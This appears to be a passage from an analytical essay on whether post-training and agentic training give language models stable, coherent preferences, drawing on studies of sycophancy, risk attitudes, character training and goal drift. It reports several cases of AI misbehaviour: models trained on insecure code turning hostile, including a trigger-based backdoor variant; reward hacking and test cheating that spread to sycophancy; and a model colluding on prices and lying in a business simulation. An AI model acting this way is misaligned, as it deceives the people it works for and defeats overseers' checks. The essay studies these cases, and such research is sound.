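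Some comparisons suggest that post-training makes a model's choices depend more on what the prompt says people want. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-trained Llama and Qwen models make more allowance for personal preference in cultural dilemmas than their base versions do. The paper suggests that training for helpful dialogue may lead a model to treat a stated preference as a legitimate goal, but the developers' descriptions of their training don't establish this.

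*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks for the source of a similar tendency by measuring the effect of individual attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. The base model already has heads that carry a stated opinion towards the answer. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest of the early heads have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve the factual answer hardly change. If an assistant's choices shift with the user's opinions, fine-tuning has apparently amplified that dependence, at least in this case.

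There is much less evidence on whether base models satisfy the axioms. The open models that Buchanan and Foster tested are all post-trained, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they call the base model in their fine-tuning experiment. Their results can therefore show how stable post-trained models are, but not how much of that stability came from post-training.

### Fine-tuning on known opinions

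Liu and colleagues started from base models and controlled which opinions the models learned. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and rewrote each question in 25 ways. They then built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They first trained every model on examples, then trained some further with GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or both. DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

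On questions that the training had covered, the models leaned towards the more common group by more than its share of the data. This pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of counting only each model's most probable answer. That method can exaggerate a lean, since a model that gives one answer a probability of 60% would appear to choose it every time. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers closer to the proportions in the data.

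The lean also extended to questions that the training hadn't covered, though it was smaller there and stopped growing once one group supplied about 70% of the data. The models were trained only on the rewritten questions and tested on the original ones, so the lean survived at least mild rewording.

Both results fit two explanations. The network may have acquired a general preference for one party's views, or it may have inferred from the examples that the person answering is a Democrat and then answered the remaining questions as a Democrat would. A researcher could distinguish these by prompting the trained model to play a Republican. If its answers switch completely, the training has changed the default character and left the others as they were.

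Earlier training was hard to undo with DPO. Liu and colleagues further trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Training on a roughly balanced set of examples removed the lean from all 11. After DPO on a balanced dataset, each version stayed close to where it had started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become neutral. The penalty formula would lead us to expect this, because DPO also measures change against a reference model, and balanced data don't push the model in either direction overall.

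Preferences that kept the same direction throughout training were also harder to change. Liu and colleagues tried to change trained models' answers, either by intervening while the models were answering or by altering their weights. They tested models that had been trained in two stages and ended up leaning Republican. Override, an intervention applied during answering, flipped 10% of the answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage and 2% if it had leaned Republican all along. One of the interventions on the weights flipped 36% and 20%, respectively. Other factors matter too, since Override flipped 39% of the answers of models that went from neutral to Democratic. Still, two models can make the same choices now and differ in how easily those choices change, and a representation theorem applied to their current choices wouldn't capture that difference.

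The lean could also pass to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models, some from different families, on the outputs of models with a known lean. The smaller models acquired it even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions, so the lean must affect more of a model's writing than just its survey answers.

### Installing an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve post-trained models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. They assumed that each model values an investment at

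expected return − risk coefficient × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

and estimated the coefficient from its choices. All twelve models were risk-averse. They also always favoured an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Eleven had transitive preferences in at least 95% of the relevant sets of three, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 86%.

These choices were less stable when the presentation changed. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two investments' positions and counted how often the seven open models chose the same position both times, and so switched investments. The models never did this when one investment was clearly better, but they did it in 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of the pairs designed to be equally good. Indifference explains some of the 42% but not the 14%, which comes from the comparisons that determine a model's attitude to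 risk.

Rewording also changed the strength of the estimated preference. Llama 3.1 8B's risk coefficient was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0002 when the options appeared in a compact format and 0.0058 when the instructions used different synonyms. On these estimates, raising an investment's standard deviation from 10% to 20% lowers its value by 2.7, 0.05 and 1.7 units respectively. Gemma 4 31B's coefficient varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050. Post-training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's choices stay the same when the prompt is reworded, although some post-trained models come fairly close in this task.

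Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk. They chose a target coefficient, calculated how strongly the model should favour each investment and adjusted the weights to match. On investments that the model hadn't seen in training, they recovered 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and position bias almost disappeared. Their standard errors contradict their claim that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the misses are tiny.

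This shows that fine-tuning can produce choices that fit a chosen utility function very closely. However, the training also penalised position bias, cycles and changes caused by adding a third, inferior option, so the model was directly trained to show most of the improvement in coherence. Despite that penalty, the more risk-averse version became more sensitive to an inferior third option than the original model. We also don't know whether either version would show the same attitude to risk when choosing a medical treatment or playing the gambler. If it didn't, the training would have taught it only how to answer one kind of question about investments, which is less than we usually mean by a preference.

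### Does reasoning make choices coherent?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which, as mentioned earlier, seems to reduce violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models with and without this step as follows:

- For completeness, they asked about each pair of options in both orders, and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or said that the options couldn't be compared.
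- For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options and looked for cycles.
- For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a lottery between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 in small steps and checked that the model switched only once.
- For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked that the model's choice stayed the same.

In the last two tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain. A model can pass them by working out averages and following the instruction, so a high score is better evidence of competence than of a preference. The other tests often set no goal, but they allowed "Indifferent" as an answer, so a model could avoid cycles by giving that answer every time.

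An example from Tak and colleagues makes it even harder to tell what the answers express. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that as an AI it has no personal preferences and can't receive money. It then considered what the user expected and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but it answered "B", the $30. Choosing the larger amount is coherent, but the reasoning doesn't present it as something the model wants.

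Reasoning models also tended to maximise average payouts without being told to. Qwen3-4B accepted almost every gamble worth more on average than the sure sum and rejected almost every gamble worth less. Without reasoning, models often responded only weakly to this difference in value. We can easily represent the reasoning version's choices with a utility function that is linear in money, which makes it a better candidate for a representation theorem.

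But its choices changed with the character it played. Tak and colleagues told the model to act as a person feeling a particular emotion. It almost never gambled when playing someone afraid, whatever the odds, and it gambled more when playing someone angry, including on bets worth less on average than the sure sum. Its violations of the axioms increased only slightly. Tak and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that make reasoning models more rational also make them more sensitive to emotional prompts. A model that reasons well about averages can apparently reason just as well about what a frightened person would do, so its choices become more coherent within each role but still differ widely between roles.

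Even without an emotional role, good results on lotteries didn't carry over to other choices. The models Tak and colleagues tested would typically pay more for an object such as a mug than they would accept for selling it. Suppose a model will pay up to $9 for a mug and sell it for as little as $7. A merchant can sell the model the mug for $9, buy it back for $7 and keep $2 each time, at least if the two offers come in separate conversations.

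One of their tasks comes close to measuring a credence. The model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that was half red or from one with an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. This fits a credence in red below 0.5 for the unknown urn, but also a dislike of unknown odds. To tell the two apart, a researcher could offer the same prize for drawing the other colour. A model with a low credence in red should then switch to the unknown urn. A model that dislikes unknown odds should choose the known urn again, and no single credence would explain both choices.

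Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that reasoning doesn't improve every kind of stability. They told four models to explain their reasoning before choosing an investment, and position bias increased in all four, though in Qwen3-8B it also reversed direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect on its choices as about 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. The models also became more responsive to returns and risk, so their choices were more decisive overall. Most of these models were not trained to reason at length, which may explain part of the difference from Tak and colleagues' findings.

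### Coherence as a by-product of accuracy

Training can also make a model's stated probabilities more coherent as a side effect. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts of real events. The model then gave fewer contradictory answers to the logically related questions in Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training hadn't rewarded consistency.

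A model that states a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain shows why this might happen. Suppose its score is the sum of its squared errors, so lower is better. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.52. The total is the same if it stays dry. If the model had stated 0.5 for both, the total would have been 0.50 either way. So under this scoring rule, the contradiction worsens the model's score whatever the weather, and training for accuracy tends to remove it.

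Fine-tuning may give a model more consistent credences than utilities, at least if its stated probabilities also guide its choices. A developer who rewards accuracy scores the forecasts in every prompt against the same weather, so a well-trained model's answers should agree even if nobody compares them. No similar fact brings its preferences about pears into line with its preferences about money. But this training rewards the model for speaking as a forecaster, so it need not make the gambler persona better calibrated, and a developer who wants convincing gamblers may prefer that it doesn't.

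### New preferences, or a different character?

In character training, developers try to give the assistant particular traits, such as curiosity or warmth. In one version, which Anthropic's Amanda Askell described in an interview, researchers write down the traits. A model then generates questions for which those traits matter, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Maiya and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of such a method. Their co-author Nathan Lambert explains in a lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, that they wrote descriptions of several personas, trained models with DPO on pairs of replies, and then trained them further on texts in which the model reflects on its own character.

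To measure the results, Maiya and colleagues told a model to express one of two traits without saying which it had chosen. Another model judged which trait each of 25,000 replies expressed. Maiya and colleagues used these judgments to give about 150 traits Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 200 points means the model expresses the higher-rated trait 76% of the time, and a gap of 400 means 91%. After training, the ratings were more spread out, which Lambert describes as the assistant becoming more "opinionated".

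A wider spread could mean that the model's preferences became stronger, or that the prompt now brings out fewer different characters, so fewer of their preferences cancel out. The second explanation is especially hard to rule out because the test's questions amount to asking the model which character it would like to play.

The two readings can predict the same behaviour from the default assistant. Suppose that before training, a prompt with no role brings out a careful character 60% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. The careful one refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the careless one 20%, so the model refuses 65% overall. After training, it refuses 91%. Training may have made the careful character appear 95% of the time and left both characters' preferences alone. Or the two may appear as often as before, but the careless one now refuses 85% of dangerous requests. We can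 test this by asking the model to play the careless character, who would still refuse 20% on the first reading but 85% on the second.

Lambert reports some evidence that trained traits persist. When users told models to break out of character, those given a persona by a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) easily did so, while those with a trained persona kept expressing its traits. So fine-tuning seems to give the assistant a more durable character than a prompt can. But telling a model to stop acting is different from asking it to play another character. A model whose default character has changed will keep that character when told to stop acting, because it has no other default to return to.

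Lambert also says that different models converged on similar personas after the same training. We would expect this if the measured preferences belong to the character, since the character was what the different networks had in common. The networks may still have lasting preferences that this test doesn't detect.

In another of his examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has learned several personas, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one, and a user asks each where to buy steroids. All of them decline, in very different styles. This looks like a preference that persists across personas, although the example covers only one question. The model also declined before the persona training, so if the refusals have a common source, it is probably the earlier post-training.

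Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the network learned a general preference for harm from examples of one kind of harm. Another is that training changed which character appears. Someone who secretly sabotages a user's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the examples made a malicious character more likely. This second explanation fits better with the persona selection model.

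A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports it. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class about security, the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was the same, but it no longer implied a malicious author. In another version, the models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and they then gave hostile answers mainly when it was present. So a single network could behave like two characters with opposed preferences, depending on a phrase unrelated to either.

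These results don't rule out a change in the network's own preferences. A network might learn to infer malice from context and also come to favour harm slightly in every role. Nguyen's results with models that had learned to give harmful advice are compatible with this, because the same kind of training reversed the coin-flip bias in one model and only reduced it in another. The most useful experiment would have the base model, the ordinary assistant and the misaligned version play the same set of other characters, and offer each character the same bets and tasks. If only the default character's choices changed, a theorem would describe that character. If the doctor's and the gambler's choices also shifted in the same direction, by more than their roles explain, we would have some reason to attribute the change to the network.

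## Does training to act over many steps make preferences hold across contexts?

The training discussed so far rewarded single answers, such as a choice between the rain bet and a sure sum. In agentic training, a model works on a task for many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, and the reward depends on the final result. A model that learns to take more time for a better chance of success must weigh time against risk, so it needs something like a ranking, at least within that task. The question is whether the ranking lasts when the task, the instructions or the character changes.

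### One score for many steps

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and only the final version gets a score. In the first step, the model can write a simple workaround, which always scores 6, or attempt a full repair. A repair that works scores 10. If the repair fails, the model uses its second step to write a hurried workaround, which scores 2. If the repair works with probability p, attempting it has an expected score of

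p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 + 8p

so the attempt is worthwhile if p is above 0.5.

The score is for the whole attempt, not its first step. As with single replies, training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If repairs work 70% of the time, attempts that begin with a repair average 7.6 and the others score 6, so training gradually favours the repair. When a repair fails, training discourages a first step that was a good choice, but over enough attempts the successes outweigh these failures.

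We can then infer a credence from the trained model's choices. Say a researcher raises the score for the simple workaround and finds that the model is equally likely to choose either option at 7.6. If the model maximises its expected score, the betting formula gives a credence of (7.6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.7 that the repair will work. But she has to know what the model would do if the repair failed. If it would give up and score nothing, the same 7.6 implies a credence of 0.76.

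Drawbacks such as extra time are measured on the same scale. Suppose the model can read the documentation first, which loses 1 point for the extra time but raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9. The better chance is worth 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, so the model should read it. If reading raised the chance only to 0.8, the gain would be 0.8 points, less than the 1 point lost, and the model should skip it.

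A model could also make the right choice out of habit. If it always attempts a repair because repairs were usually rewarded in training, then 70% describes the training tasks, and the model may have no estimate of its chances on the current task. The researcher could check by making the fault harder to repair or changing the scores in the prompt. A model that acts on a credence should attempt fewer repairs when they are less likely to work.

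Models' stated estimates of their own success don't reliably improve over a long task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models how likely they were to succeed after every tool call in a software repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models gave estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the start. The researchers didn't offer the models a guaranteed score for stopping, so we don't know whether their choices would have revealed better credences than their statements.

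### Why the scale may stop at the edge of the task

Suppose a minute of work lowers the score by 0.1 points in one repair task and by a full point in another with an urgent deadline. A 10-percentage-point improvement in the chance of success is worth 0.8 points in both. A well-trained model will therefore spend up to 8 minutes on that improvement in the first task and up to 48 seconds in the second. Both choices are optimal, but no single exchange rate between time and success fits them. We could still describe one agent whose utility depends on the task, much as the value of money depended on the weather in the rain case. That description doesn't settle whether the agent would give up a point in one task for a point in the other, because training included no comparison between them.

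In longer tasks, a single score depends on more trade-offs. A model that runs a small business for a simulated year has to weigh inventory, advertising and customers' goodwill against each other by their effect on final profit. So training on longer tasks could plausibly produce preferences that rank a wider range of options. But profit is the score for only one task, and the model might make quite different trade-offs when asked to run a charity.

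### Several goals that fit the same training

Suppose that throughout training, the model repaired programs properly, scored well and behaved like a conscientious programmer. We could describe what it learned as "do what this task asks", "obtain a high score" or "act as a diligent assistant would". These descriptions imply different behavior only in situations absent from training.

| New situation | Do what this task asks | Obtain a high score | Act as a diligent assistant would |
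|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects correct programs | Write a correct program and fail the test | Write whatever passes the test | Write a correct program and report the faulty test |
| The user says that nobody will score the work | Work as usual | Have no reason to prefer good work to bad | Work as usual |
| The user changes the request halfway, but the scoring stays the same | Unclear, since the task has changed | Finish the original request | Follow the new request |
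| The model notices a serious fault outside the task | Ignore it | Ignore it | Tell the user |

Each prediction also depends on what the model believes. A model that wants a high score will work as usual if it doubts the user's claim that nobody will score the work. So one surprising choice is rarely enough to tell the goals apart, for the same reason that one bet wasn't enough to separate the doctor's credence from his utility.

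When a score and the intended task diverge during training, models can learn to raise the score instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both the score and true performance in models that learned to cheat. Cheating began when true performance levelled off in two models and when true performance fell in two others. We would expect this, since the training rewarded cheating. It doesn't show that the models represented the score as a goal, because they could have learned only which tricks work.

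The descriptions also suggest different answers about whose preference it is. A preference for acting as a diligent assistant would belongs to the assistant persona, while a preference for a high score could belong to the network or to a character who cares about scores. Marks and colleagues mention that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulated business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This seems out of character for a diligent and honest assistant, but it would be ordinary behaviour for a ruthless manager.

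Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism for switching characters that could also produce a goal belonging to no character. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might keep switching characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character could be indifferent to engagement, and we would find the preference only by looking at which character appears when.

### What long tasks do and don't show

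The best-known evidence against Herrmann and Levinstein's premise that models do no long-term planning comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

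The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

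A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a post on Ramez Naam's website, uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but even a horizon of a few hours requires a model to work towards a goal through many intermediate steps.

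The horizon also doesn't give a model's probability of success on a particular task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's credences about its own success were accurate, they would be close to 1 or 0 for most of these tasks, although its overall success rate is near one half.

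More importantly, being able to act for hours is different from having stable preferences. METR's tests measure how well a model reaches the goal of a given task. An accountant may work competently for a bank one week and for its rival the next, and we learn little from this about which she wants to succeed. A model must keep to a goal to finish a long task, so a long horizon is some evidence that the goal persists within a thread, but not that the model would pursue it in a new thread with different instructions.

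### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether goals persist by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The model then received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but didn't order it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score would be 0.2.

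When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The models may have learned to care about emissions, but Arike and colleagues say that differences between the two sets of messages could also explain the gap. Drift fell sharply when the prompt included an instruction to ignore everything except the goal.

Another test required models to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 profit-seeking steps, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Conversation length was apparently not the main cause, since replacing the profit phase with filler text of equal length mostly produced less drift. When nonsense replaced the models' earlier replies, they drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. Arike and colleagues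 take this as tentative evidence that models imitate the pattern of their earlier replies. The persona account would predict some imitation, because a character who has bought oil shares for 16 quarters seems likely to buy more. But copying nonsense looks more like a general tendency to continue patterns than like playing a character.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to models including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each one ten times. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude and Gemini with reasoning typically recognised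 the right goal but struggled to carry it out, so not every failure was a change of preference.

In another experiment, the same model worked throughout, but after 15 steps the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with reasoning usually did too. Claude's persistence would look like a stable preference for profit to someone who didn't know that the earlier prompt had set that goal. Since reasoning was enough to change the result, the persistence probably came more from how the model processed its context than from any preference for profit.

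When the system prompt asked for profits and the user asked for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user. Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, even though it was more prone to drift in other settings. So resistance to drift doesn't show that a model has a general preference for obeying the system prompt.

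Results also varied with the setting. Menon and colleagues told models to put insured patients first in a simulated emergency room, then pressed them to put the sickest first instead. Most recent models kept to the assigned rule, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift better than they did in the trading simulation. Drift remains a problem in longer work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a separate supervising model to correct it, because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

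All these goals came from prompts. Seeing which instructions a model abandons most easily can help reveal preferences it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For instance, one instruction was to export user records with names intact, and its opposite was to anonymise them. In half the conditions, the code included comments with arguments against the instruction. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

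GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to keep names intact when the comments contained arguments for privacy, but almost never broke the instruction to anonymise. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, showed the opposite tendency and stopped anonymising under pressure. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, its violation rate under pressure reached 100% by the ninth task.

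This is better evidence of a learned preference than anything in the trading simulation, because the lean went against the instructions. However, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to keep names until the comments appeared, and comments can change beliefs as well as appeal to values. According to one comment, outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. A model that cared only about its employer's interests might reasonably conclude that the instruction was out of date. The comments against privacy may just have been less convincing.

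Even if GPT-5 mini does value privacy, that preference more naturally belongs to the assistant persona than to the network, since developers commonly train assistants to protect personal data. Saebo and colleagues didn't ask the models to play other characters. If GPT-5 mini protected the records just as often while playing a careless contractor, that would be some reason to attribute the preference to the network.

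### Shortcuts that spread

Some habits that models learn from rewards do appear in tasks where those habits weren't rewarded. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit flaws in the reward for coding tasks also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of exploiting the reward in coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating carried over to a separate set of programming problems, and at lower rates to harder ones, where cheating may also be harder.

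There are two possible explanations, as with the models trained on insecure code. The network may have learned to seek high scores wherever it can, or the training may have made the assistant into a character who cuts corners.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling the model that flattery will lower its score. A network that seeks high scores should stop flattering, while a corner-cutting character might well continue. She could also rewrite the training prompts to permit the shortcut, as in the control experiment with insecure code. The shortcut would still earn the same reward, so if the habit still spread, the persona account would not easily explain it.

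### Does longer training make models less like personas?

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues left open whether the persona account will become less accurate as developers do more post-training. One of their reasons for trusting the account is that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which supports the claim. In another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch, which counts against it. They also cite a comparison in which under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. This seems to support the persona account, though a few new features could still have a large effect on choices.

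Their impression was that the account did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They expect it to be a worse guide if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Even then, the network might construct a suitable character from what it has read about earlier AI systems.

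The drift and reward experiments published since then don't settle this question. Menon and colleagues and Saebo and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, so they couldn't isolate the effect of more agentic training. Their results are consistent with context still deciding much of what a model pursues. The cases in which shortcuts spread show that training can change behaviour well beyond the rewarded task, but a change in the simulated character explains them about as well as a change in the network.

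A more direct test would be to save copies of one network at several stages of agentic training and give each copy the repair task while it plays the assistant, the doctor and the gambler. Suppose that early on, the doctor attempts a full repair only if he thinks it has at least an 80% chance of working, and the gambler only if he thinks it has at least a 40% chance. If these two thresholds stay the same while the assistant's settles at 50%, the training has shaped the assistant persona. If all three move to 50%, the preference may belong to the network, or the three personas may just have become better at working out which choice scores highest.

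The researcher would therefore need choices that aren't scored, such as how long each character spends on a letter to a friend. She could also use text in which nobody has a task, such as the log of an automated test that breaks off before the result. A network that had come to favour success for its own sake might give "passed" a higher probability than its base model does, even when failure looks likely from the log. If this bias grew with each stage of agentic training and stayed the same when she altered the assistant's character, it would be hard to explain as the assistant's preference.
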